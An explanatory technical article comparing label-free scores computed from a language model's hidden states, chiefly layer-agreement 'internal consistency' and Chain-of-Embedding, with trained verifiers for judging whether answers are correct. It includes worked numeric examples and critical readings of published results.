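# Judging a language model's answers from its hidden states, compared with training verifiers on labelled data

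## What is scored, and what counts as a label

Scoring a language model's answers means giving each answer a number that should be higher when the answer is right. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is correct, so users need another way to tell good answers from bad. There are two broad approaches. One computes the number from the model's own activations, the vectors it produces while generating each word, without any training. The other trains a second model, called a verifier, on examples that carry some information about what is right.

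Suppose a company has run a model on 1,000 customer questions and must decide which answers to trust. There is no answer key, and no expert has time to read all the answers. The company has the questions, the answers and, if the model runs on its own machines, everything the model computed while producing them. It may also have an older batch of similar questions with known answers, which would make a big difference.

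### From tokens to hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens: it reads from the vectors of earlier tokens and writes to the vector of the present one. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, so the running vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this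 running sum the residual stream. In symbols, for one token,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $F_\ell$ is whatever the two blocks of layer $\ell$ add. ($F_\ell$ also depends on the earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state: what the model holds for one token after one layer.

After the last layer, $L$, the output head normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token. A function called softmax turns the resulting 50,257 scores into probabilities that sum to one:

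$$p = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U).$$

The model picks the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

A 100-token answer from the largest GPT-2 produces 4,900 vectors, including each token's starting vector, or about 7.8 million numbers. A scoring method has to reduce these to a single number. Much of the difference between the methods is in which tokens and layers they keep.

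### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

Since every layer writes into the same stream, one can apply the output head early and see which word comes out. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U).$$

The formula differs from the one for the model's real output only in the subscript. Early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, middle layers often gave a fair guess, and later layers refined it, though the refinement did not always help. For example, after "model with 175", from a passage about GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, an intermediate guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma.

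The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that remainder to zero. The results can be meaningless, because a model could rotate its vectors between layers and still compute the same outputs. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this because additive layers make it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

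Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. On BLOOM and OPT, its top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also favours some words regardless of context. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B they measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the same family. This bias is a problem for counting how many layers "agree" with an answer, because a lens that favours "True" will produce agreement with "True" whatever the question was.

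Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a small correction for each layer, replacing $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the output head. The correction is trained to match the model's own final distribution, so it needs ordinary text but no labels for which answers are right. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers with the plain lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned one. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that learned corrections may obscure intermediate steps and give predictions that resemble the final output. A learned lens is therefore poorly suited to detecting disagreement between middle and final layers, because it is trained to reduce that disagreement.

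A newer variant, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), replaces the skipped layers with their average linear effect over a thousand prompts, and also needs no labels. However, a post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. The logit lens was already known to work on GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to models where the logit lens fails.

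### Four kinds of supervision

Supervision here means information about what is right that comes from outside the model under test. Papers loosely call it "labels" or "annotations", terms that cover at least four different things. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, one of which illustrates the differences: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get?

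| Kind of supervision | For the cookie problem | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 6 | The problem's writer, once per question |
| Reference solution | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | A person or a stronger model, once per question |
| Correctness label computed from the gold answer | "Right" for a model's solution that ends in 6, "wrong" for one that ends in 8 | A program that compares two answers, once per solution |
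| Human step label | "Positive", "negative" or "neutral" beside each line of a model's solution | A person who reads the solution, once per step |

Gold answers and reference solutions are specific to a question and can exist before any model attempts it. Correctness labels and step labels apply only to a particular attempt, so a new model's attempts need new labels.

Labelling solutions by their final answers takes far less human work than labelling their steps. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and marked each solution by its final answer, which turned 7,500 gold answers into 750,000 correctness labels with no further human work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected a similar number of labels, 800,000 for steps in 75,000 solutions, but people made every judgement, about eleven per solution.

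Paying people to label solutions provides information about the reasoning. A model that solves Beth's problem by adding 4 and 2 also gets 6, so the program marks it right, but a human reader would mark the addition as a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge such false positives.

The gold answer can be wrong too. In another GSM8K problem, which Cobbe and colleagues print as a sample, Tina buys 36 sodas for six people. Three drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3, gets 25, and answers 11. A model's correct answer of 14 would get the label "wrong", and a verifier trained on the printed solution would learn from a faulty step. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of the problems contain breaking errors. That rate is low, but it limits how literally we can take small differences between methods.

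None of the four exists for the company's 1,000 answers, so a verifier would have to learn from other questions and generalize to these. A label-free score, whose formula is not fitted to correctness labels, can be computed immediately. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the label-free setting strictly, as one with no true answers, external tools or supervised training. But its formulation also counts an answer as correct when the score exceeds a threshold, and the aim is to find the best threshold. Finding it, or checking whether the score works on the questions at hand, requires correctness labels from some source.

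### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

AUROC, the usual measure of a score, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six right–wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. If 700 of the company's 1,000 answers are right, there are 210,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that 42,000 of them are in the wrong order.

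"AUC" sometimes means something other than AUROC. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) uses it for the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the fraction of questions the model answers, most confident first. For the five answers above, accuracy goes 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.6 as coverage grows, an average of 0.80. A perfect ordering would average only 0.87, because two of the answers are wrong. An AUC of 68.8 in the paper's results is therefore not an AUROC of 0.688, and it depends on the model's overall accuracy.

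AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration, in the usual sense, depends on their values, so 80 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. Scores can rank answers well without being calibrated, and can be calibrated without ranking answers well. Dividing the five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but gives the highest-scoring answer a stated chance of only 9 per cent of being right. Giving every answer 0.6 instead makes the scores perfectly calibrated on this set, since three of the five answers are right, but useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

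Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, use the word in the weaker sense. The condition they set is

$$\text{Score}_i \le \text{Score}_j \iff p(\text{answer } i \text{ is right}) \le p(\text{answer } j \text{ is right}),$$

which is a requirement on order alone. A score could satisfy it and still be ten times too low. Converting such a score into a trustworthy probability takes correctness labels, if only enough to fit a simple curve.

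### Abstaining, voting and picking the best

The company needs a system that abstains, sending out answers that score above a threshold and holding back the rest. The other two common uses of scores need several sampled solutions to the same question. Self-consistency picks the most common final answer among them and uses no score. Xie and colleagues turn this into a weighted vote by adding up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. In their basic procedure, Cobbe and colleagues sample 100 solutions and return the one their verifier scores highest.

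These rules can disagree on the same samples. Suppose a model tries the cookie problem six times. It answers 8 three times, with a score of 0.3 each time; 6 twice, with a score of 0.6 each time; and 12 once, with a score of 0.8. The plain vote picks 8. The weighted vote picks 6, because its scores add up to 1.2, compared with 0.9 for 8 and 0.8 for 12. Choosing the sample with the highest score gives 12.

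So a score can have a good AUROC and still be unsuitable for a given use. Weighted voting depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order: cubing all six scores would keep their order but make 12 win the vote. AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can have a high AUROC across 1,000 different questions, and the company could use it quite well for abstaining, but it would be useless for choosing among six attempts at one question, because the difficulty is the same for every attempt.

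### Where the contrast comes from

Xie and colleagues distinguished the two approaches when they introduced internal consistency, the share of intermediate layers whose decoded answer matches the model's final one. They called it "off-the-shelf", in contrast to methods that "require additional training and human annotations". Their two examples of such methods were from Ye and Durrett and from *GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023).

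Both of those methods train something, but the term "human annotations" covers very different requirements. Ye and Durrett fitted a handful of parameters to the gold answers of at most 128 examples, with a few written explanations in the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues trained a verifier of about 340 million parameters on reference solutions, which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for four of their six datasets. Neither method needs people to grade a model's reasoning line by line, which Khalifa and colleagues presented as an advantage of theirs.

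To use internal consistency "off-the-shelf", the user must also be able to read the model's hidden states. Ye and Durrett ran their calibrator on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that they could reach only through an interface returning text and probabilities, so they could not have run internal consistency on it.

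## Scoring an answer by how many layers agree with it

Internal consistency grew out of an experiment with probes, small classifiers trained to predict something from a hidden state. Xie and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, logic puzzles about made-up creatures and had it reason step by step. At the end of each step, they trained one probe per layer to predict whether the right answer was "True" or "False". The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but at the last two steps their accuracy differed between the middle and late layers. They took this to mean that middle layers can hold useful information that late layers fail to use, so disagreement between layers might indicate a wrong answer.

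The probes learned from gold answers. The score that came out of the experiment has nothing to train.

### From layers to a score

The method applies to questions with a one-token answer, "True" or "False". The user takes the hidden states at the position where the model produces that token and applies the logit lens to each layer. In middle layers the most likely token is often an ordinary word and not an answer at all, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports for models that had to answer A or B. So the procedure looks only at the two possible answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

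$$\hat p_\ell(\text{True}) = \frac{p_\ell(\text{True})}{p_\ell(\text{True}) + p_\ell(\text{False})}.$$

Because the lens is biased, a layer's answer can't be decoded as "True" whenever the probability of "True" exceeds 0.5. On the logic puzzles, the penultimate layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90 per cent whatever the question. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the score compares 31 of them with the last. If ten of those 31 had this bias, they would add 0.32 (10/31) to the score of every "True" answer and nothing to the score of any "False" one.

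Xie and colleagues therefore balance each layer separately, comparing its probability of "True" on each question with its typical value. They compute $\hat p_\ell(\text{True})$ for every question in the dataset, find the median, and decode "True" only at or above it. Suppose a layer gives 0.98, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.91 on four questions. With a threshold of 0.5, it decodes "True" for all four. The median is 0.945, so after balancing it decodes "True" for the first two questions and "False" for the others.

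With $\hat y^\ell$ for the answer decoded from layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^L$ for the final answer, the score is

$$\text{InternalConsistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y^\ell = \hat y^L\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A balanced layer that has no information about the question will still match about half the time, by luck. Xie and colleagues found the early layers very noisy, so a fair part of every score is probably luck of this kind.

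Balancing uses no correctness label for any single answer, but it needs a batch of questions, since one question has no useful median. It also assumes that about half the right answers are "True". Xie and colleagues made sure of this in their tests, for example by dropping 796 of the 2,033 "True" questions in one dataset to match the 1,237 "False" ones. The company with 1,000 customer questions can't do that without knowing the answers. If 80 per cent of its questions were really "True", even a layer that ranked them perfectly would decode 30 per cent of them wrongly, because splitting at the median always labels half the questions "True" and half "False".

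### Turning the score into a vote

The main use of the score is as the weight in a weighted vote over sampled solutions.

Suppose a model generates five solutions. Three end in "True" and score 0.5 each, and two end in "False" and score 0.9 each. Self-consistency picks "True" by three votes to two. Weighting each vote by its score gives 1.5 for "True" and 1.8 for "False", so "False" wins.

Xie and colleagues print a real pair from Mistral-7B, a model by the French company Mistral. The puzzle asks whether Polly, who is a jompus, is amenable. Its premises include that jompuses are tumpuses, that tumpuses are yumpuses and that no yumpus is amenable, so the answer is "False". One solution follows this chain and scores 0.875. Another makes up a rule, that jompuses are impuses, and since impuses are amenable it concludes "True". It scores 0.656. (These are 28/32 and 21/32. Mistral-7B also has 32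 layers, so the formula should give multiples of 1/31, and the code probably counts one layer more than the formula does. The difference is too small to matter.)

The two scores are the highest and lowest among the solutions sampled for that puzzle, and they are much closer together than the 0.9 and 0.5 of the invented example, so the weights can overturn only a narrow majority. In the most favourable case with 40 solutions, every "False" would have the top score and every "True" the bottom one. Eighteen "False" votes would then total 15.8 and beat 22 "True" votes at 14.4, but 17 would lose to 23. If other questions have a similar spread of scores, the weighted vote will usually give the same answer as the plain one.

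### What the experiments measured

The main tests use four models from 2023 and four true-or-false datasets. The models are Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, and Mixtral 8×7B, a larger Mistral model that routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. All are base models, without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. BoolQ has questions about a short passage, and CoinFlip asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone. PrOntoQA is the set with the made-up creatures, and ProofWriter has similar three-step deductions with real concepts.

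The models sampled 40 solutions for each question. Xie and colleagues used two kinds of prompt, each with a few worked examples. Chain-of-thought prompts lead the model to write out its reasoning. Least-to-most prompts first split the question into easier sub-questions, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected.

They compared the weighted vote with three alternatives. Greedy decoding generates one solution by always choosing the most likely next token. Self-consistency takes an unweighted vote. The third method weights votes by the probability margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answer tokens at the last layer. The figures below are mean percentage accuracies over the four datasets, after an adjustment that forces half of each method's answers to be "True".

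| Model and prompt | Greedy | Plain vote | Margin-weighted | Consistency-weighted | Consistency, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, chain-of-thought | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, chain-of-thought | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, chain-of-thought | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
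| Llama-2-7B, least-to-most | 63.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, least-to-most | 73.5 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B, least-to-most | 74.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, least-to-most | 78.7 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

Xie and colleagues describe the improvement as 1.8 to 4.9 per cent across models. Those numbers match the gap between a consistency-weighted vote over 40 solutions and a single greedily decoded solution, both with chain-of-thought prompts. An unweighted vote often accounts for most of that gap. For Mistral-7B, it provides 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained over greedy decoding. Weighting the vote adds 0.6 to 1.7 points with chain-of-thought prompts and 0.1 to 1.2 with least-to-most prompts.

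Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the weights raise accuracy over the plain vote in 23, leave it unchanged in seven and lower it in two, so the score does seem to carry some information about correctness. But on a dataset of 500 questions, a gain of one percentage point is five more correct answers, and the results table has no error bars. Using ten random seeds averages out random variation from sampling solutions, but not from the choice of questions.

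Oddly, the method also doesn't improve accuracy in the case that inspired it. On PrOntoQA with chain-of-thought prompts, Llama-2-7B gets 49.0 per cent with both the plain vote and the weighted one, which is chance level.

For a user, the most important comparison is with the probability margin, because it needs no hidden states and works through any interface that returns token probabilities. With chain-of-thought prompts, internal consistency beats the margin by 0.2 to 1.2 points. With least-to-most prompts, the margin is ahead on three of the four models, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. On these results, it's hard to argue that reading 31 extra layers is much better than using the probability margin from the last one.

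Besides using the score for voting, Xie and colleagues plot its distribution for right and wrong answers and the accuracy at each score level. Wrong answers typically score lower. The paper includes no AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the score would sort the company's answers into those to send and those to hold back.

### Tuning the layer weights

The basic score treats a noisy early layer and an informative late one alike. In a second version, Xie and colleagues give each layer its own weight,

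$$\text{Score} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat y^\ell = \hat y^L\},$$

and fit the weights on 500 held-out samples per dataset. There is one weight per layer, so 32 numbers for Mistral-7B. The last column of the table shows the result. Over the plain vote the tuned version gains 1.5 to 2.3 points with chain-of-thought prompts and 1.3 to 3.6 with least-to-most prompts, and its mean beats the probability margin in all eight rows.

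They also tested whether weights tuned on PrOntoQA work on the other three datasets. The means stay within 0.2 points of those obtained by tuning on each dataset separately. Even the weights tuned for Llama-2-7B transfer, although that model answers PrOntoQA at chance level under chain-of-thought prompts. This suggests that the tuned weights reflect something general about which layers are useful, perhaps little more than that the early ones are not.

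The transfer test also gives a rough idea of the noise. On PrOntoQA itself, the tuned and transferred versions should be identical, since both use weights from PrOntoQA, yet their accuracies differ by up to 0.4 points. The untuned score beats the plain vote by less than that for Mixtral and Llama-2-13B with least-to-most prompts (0.1 and 0.3 points).

Xie and colleagues give the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps for the tuned version, but not the loss or the target. Weights that make a vote more accurate have to come from some information about which votes were right, so the target was almost certainly the gold answer. If so, the tuned score depends on labels and is a small trained verifier with 32 or 40 parameters. It was tuned on 500 samples, about four times Ye and Durrett's maximum of 128 examples. The evaluation uses at least 500 questions from each dataset and CoinFlip has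 only 500, so the source of the tuning samples is a little unclear. "Samples" may mean sampled solutions rather than questions.

A user with 500 gold answers could instead use them to train a probe on the hidden states or fit a correction to the probability margin. Xie and colleagues did not compare either method with the tuned weights, so their results don't show whether layer agreement is a good use of the gold answers.

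### Why the layers might disagree

Xie and colleagues looked for a cause in the network's attention and its feed-forward blocks, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. They measured attention from the answer position to the premises, the question and the written reasoning, and found that attention to the question and the reasoning is strongest in the middle layers. Each feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, some of which push the model towards a particular answer. To find these vectors, they trained a probe on the last hidden state to predict the model's own output, then picked out the 0.1 per cent of vectors most closely aligned with the probe, which are concentrated in the late layers.

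Their explanation is that different layers process the reasoning and determine the output, so a good conclusion in the middle layers can be lost before it gets there. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they did not change anything inside the model to see whether the answer changed too. The probe also came from the last hidden state, so vectors in late layers might align with it best even if this explanation is wrong.

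Later work supports part of this account. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) tracked candidate answers through every layer of 15 models and found that middle layers are not consistently more or less truthful than the last layer. In some failures, the true answer leads through most of the network but loses at the end, as Xie and colleagues describe. In others, several false answers remain competitive throughout. For example, when one model was asked what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name, the true reply, that cats can't ask, led at an intermediate layer, but false alternatives remained competitive and the model's final answer was "catnip". Layer agreement should catch the first kind of error, but it will miss errors in which the same false answer leads from early on, because nearly every layer then agrees with the final answer.

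The logit lens may also be unable to read some of what the middle layers hold. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) fitted a direction in each layer's hidden states to predict correctness. On Mistral-7B, one of the models Xie and colleagues used, layer 17 of 32 worked best. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar peak, at 60 to 65 per cent of the depth, with trained probes on newer Qwen and Ministral models. But *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens and found that right and wrong predictions separate most clearly at the last layer, though a similar trend appears several layers earlier. These results are compatible because a trained readout can use any direction of the hidden state, whereas the lens can use only the directions that the output head uses, and the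 output head fits the last layer best. The middle layers may well contain a strong signal about correctness that internal consistency mostly misses.

### Answers longer than one token

The restriction to "True" and "False" is a serious limitation. The answer to Beth's cookie problem could be any number, so there is no pair of options to rescale and no median that splits them. An answer of several tokens also has no single position at which to count layers, and most of the company's customers want answers of a sentence or two.

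Two methods partly overcome this limitation. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no match with the probability that each layer gives to the final token. This works for any vocabulary but still covers only one token. Ranade handles longer answers by averaging the log-probability of their tokens at every layer. That requires a list of candidate answers and a separate pass through the model for each, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than open questions.

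*MICE for CATs* (2025) takes this idea furthest, applying it to models that write calls to software tools. It decodes a whole output from each layer and measures how similar each is to the final output. A classifier trained on labelled examples then combines these similarities with the model's final confidence to produce the score. One version trained on 300 examples beat a kernel-regression baseline trained on all 1,500. Similarities from the second half of the layers helped more than those from the first half, which fits with the noisy early layers in the true-or-false tests. The idea therefore extends to realistic outputs, but in this form it needs correctness labels.

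### Tests on newer models

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested something very close to the link between agreement and correctness outside the original experiments. They used five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo, and multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. For each question, they found the layer from which the leading answer no longer changes. When an answer settles late, fewer layers are certain to match it, so if internal consistency predicts correctness, wrong answers should settle later than right ones.

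Models tend to settle on wrong answers at slightly later layers than right ones. Of the 85 correlations Kim and colleagues report between settling late and being wrong, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3, which would account for 9 per cent of the variance. Those 58 are 68 per cent of the table's entries, although the paper's text gives the share as 80 per cent. On BoolQ, which Xie and colleagues also used, the correlations range from −0.08 to 0.23 when the passage is supplied. Kim and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer at much the same layer whether they are right or wrong. Their test may understate the effect, since they used the tuned lens, which tends to hide disagreement between layers.

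*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) makes a stronger version of the same claim, that in multiple-choice tasks the ranking of the options stabilises at a layer that is fixed for a given model. If that were strictly true, all later layers would match the final answer on every question, and internal consistency would vary only because of the earlier layers.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined outputs to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. True and false outputs became fixed at the same late stage, after at least 85 per cent of the layers, and their paths up to that point were nearly the same. A score based on layer agreement would therefore give no warning about these confident errors. They are the errors for which a second check would be most useful, because the probability margin can already flag errors with low final confidence.

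In models that write long reasoning before they answer, less agreement between layers can go with more accurate answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared each layer's full distribution with the last layer's for every token a model generated, and counted the share of tokens that settle only in the last 15 per cent or so of the layers. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, solutions with a higher share of these tokens were more accurate, with a mean correlation of 0.687, whereas the reverse would hold if agreement between layers always meant correctness. The correlation is somewhat inflated because they sorted the solutions into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter. Still, a plain vote among the half of 48 solutions with the highest share matched or beat the vote over all 48 in all eight comparisons,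 using about half the generated tokens.

The two findings need not conflict. Internal consistency is measured at one token, the answer, after the reasoning is complete. Chen and colleagues look at all the tokens, and in their example stock words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while results that follow an equals sign settle late. A solution with many late-settling tokens might therefore contain more calculation and less filler. They also noticed that when an answer is repeated, it tends to show up in earlier layers than it did the first time, so a solution could score high on both measures. Even if more agreement is better at the answer token, it may not be better across the whole text, so that needs to be checked separately.

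Recent evidence on weighted voting is mixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote significantly after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five would have done so, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted votes agreed with the plain vote 98.5 per cent of the time and were right in 56.3 per cent of the remaining cases. Layer agreement was not among the signals tested, but the narrow spread in the Polly example suggests that its weights would also seldom change the winner. Althoubi also found that the log-probability of the answer predicted correctness in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, but predicted error with it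 on.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports better results from weighting votes differently. The method cuts each solution short, has the model finish it again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. With equal compute, this beat existing weighted voting methods, especially on harder benchmarks, and it needs no access to hidden states. It works best where right answers recur more often than wrong ones.

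## Scoring an answer by the path of its hidden states across layers

Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, treats the hidden states from the first layer to the last as points on a path and computes a score from the path's shape, without decoding anything. It works on answers of any length, whereas internal consistency is limited to one-token answers because it turns each layer's hidden state into a word. CoE also needs no list of possible answers or batch of other questions, so the company could score each of its 1,000 answers separately.

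### Measuring the path

An answer of $T$ tokens has $T$ hidden states at every layer. CoE averages them, so that each layer has a single vector:

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,\ell}.$$

For a 100-token answer from the largest GPT-2, this reduces 4,900 vectors to 49. CoE then takes two measurements for each step from one layer to the next. $M(\bar h_\ell, \bar h_{\ell+1})$ is the distance between the two vectors, and $A(\bar h_\ell, \bar h_{\ell+1})$ is the angle between them as seen from the origin. (So $A$ is not the bend in the path. A path can run straight past the origin and still have large angles.)

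Some answers start and end further apart than others, which would make their paths longer whatever happened in between. CoE therefore divides each measurement by its value for the direct jump from the first vector to the last. The first version of the score, CoE-R, subtracts the angles from the distances:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(\bar h_\ell,\bar h_{\ell+1})}{M(\bar h_0,\bar h_L)} - \frac{A(\bar h_\ell,\bar h_{\ell+1})}{A(\bar h_0,\bar h_L)}\right).$$

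Summed over the layers, the first term is the length of the path divided by the direct distance, and the second is the total turning divided by the direct turn. Both ratios are at least 1. For a straight path, both equal 1 and the score is 0.

For example, a model with two layers and two-dimensional hidden states might produce a path from (1,0) through (1,1) to (0,2). The steps have lengths 1 and 1.41, and the direct distance from start to end is 2.24, so the ratio of path length to direct distance is 1.08. Each step turns the hidden state by 45 degrees, and the angle between the first and last states is 90 degrees, so the angle ratio is 1. CoE-R is the difference between the two ratios divided by the number of layers, which is (1.08 − 1)/2, or about 0.04. Moving the middle point to (3,3) leaves both angles at 45 degrees but makes the path about three times as long as the direct distance,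 and the score rises to about 1.01.

CoE-R is therefore higher for only some detours. If the middle point is (1,−1), the path is again longer than the direct one, but the vector first turns 45 degrees away from its final direction and then 135 degrees back, and the extra turning lowers the score by more than the extra length raises it.

| Middle point | Length ratio | Angle ratio | CoE-R | CoE-C |
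|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| (3,3) | 3.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| (1,−1) | 1.86 | 2.00 | −0.07 | 0.74 |

The last column gives the second version, CoE-C, in which the C stands for complex numbers. It represents each step as an arrow whose length is $M$ and whose direction is $A$, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average. Writing $M_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ for the two measurements of a step,

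$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell\cos A_\ell\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell\sin A_\ell\Big)^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues give this formula with raw distances, but their pseudocode divides each distance by the first-to-last distance, as the table does. The two versions can rank answers differently, so anyone reimplementing the score has to choose between them.

Arrows partly cancel when they point in different directions, so CoE-C depends on how much the angles differ from each other, not on how large they are. If every step turned by an extra 20 degrees, all the arrows would rotate together and the score would stay the same. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C falls as the angles grow, as CoE-R does, but their derivation changes one angle at a time. In practice CoE-C is close to a measure of path length alone, which is why it ranks the (1,−1) path above the direct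 one, while CoE-R ranks it below.

### The original tests

Wang and colleagues chose the signs in these formulas after looking at one model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, whose right answers had longer paths and smaller angles than its wrong ones on four datasets. They then tested the scores on seven chat models (two sizes of Llama-3, two of Qwen2, and one each of Llama-2, Qwen1.5 and Mistral). The questions came from six datasets in four domains. A program labelled the answers right or wrong by matching final answers, and the scoring did not use these labels.

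The table gives AUROC averaged over the seven models and multiplied by 100, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. The second column shows the best of the ten other label-free scores compared in each domain.

| Domain | Best of ten other scores | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 66.1, entropy of the token probabilities | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 55.2, the same entropy | 63.2 | 63.5 |
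| Knowledge (MMLU) | 56.1, similarity of resampled answers | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Understanding (Belebele) | 59.3, spread of hidden states over samples | 66.5 | 65.0 |

CoE-C beats all ten alternatives in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and domain. It reaches 79.4 and 84.3 in mathematics with the two largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. These are good results for a score that requires only one answer and no labels.

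Outside mathematics, though, the alternatives are easy to beat. An AUROC of 64 in the knowledge domain still means that 36 per cent of right–wrong pairs are in the wrong order. Averages also hide some failures. With Llama-3-8B, CoE-C averages 55.9 across the two reasoning datasets. It scores 60.5 on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, which implies about 51 on CommonsenseQA, hardly better than guessing.

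The worst result is CoE-R's score of 38.4 with Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics. It ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one 62 per cent of the time. Reversing the ranking would raise the score to 61.6, but a user without labels could not tell that it needed reversing. With the same model, CoE-R scores 49.5 in the knowledge domain.

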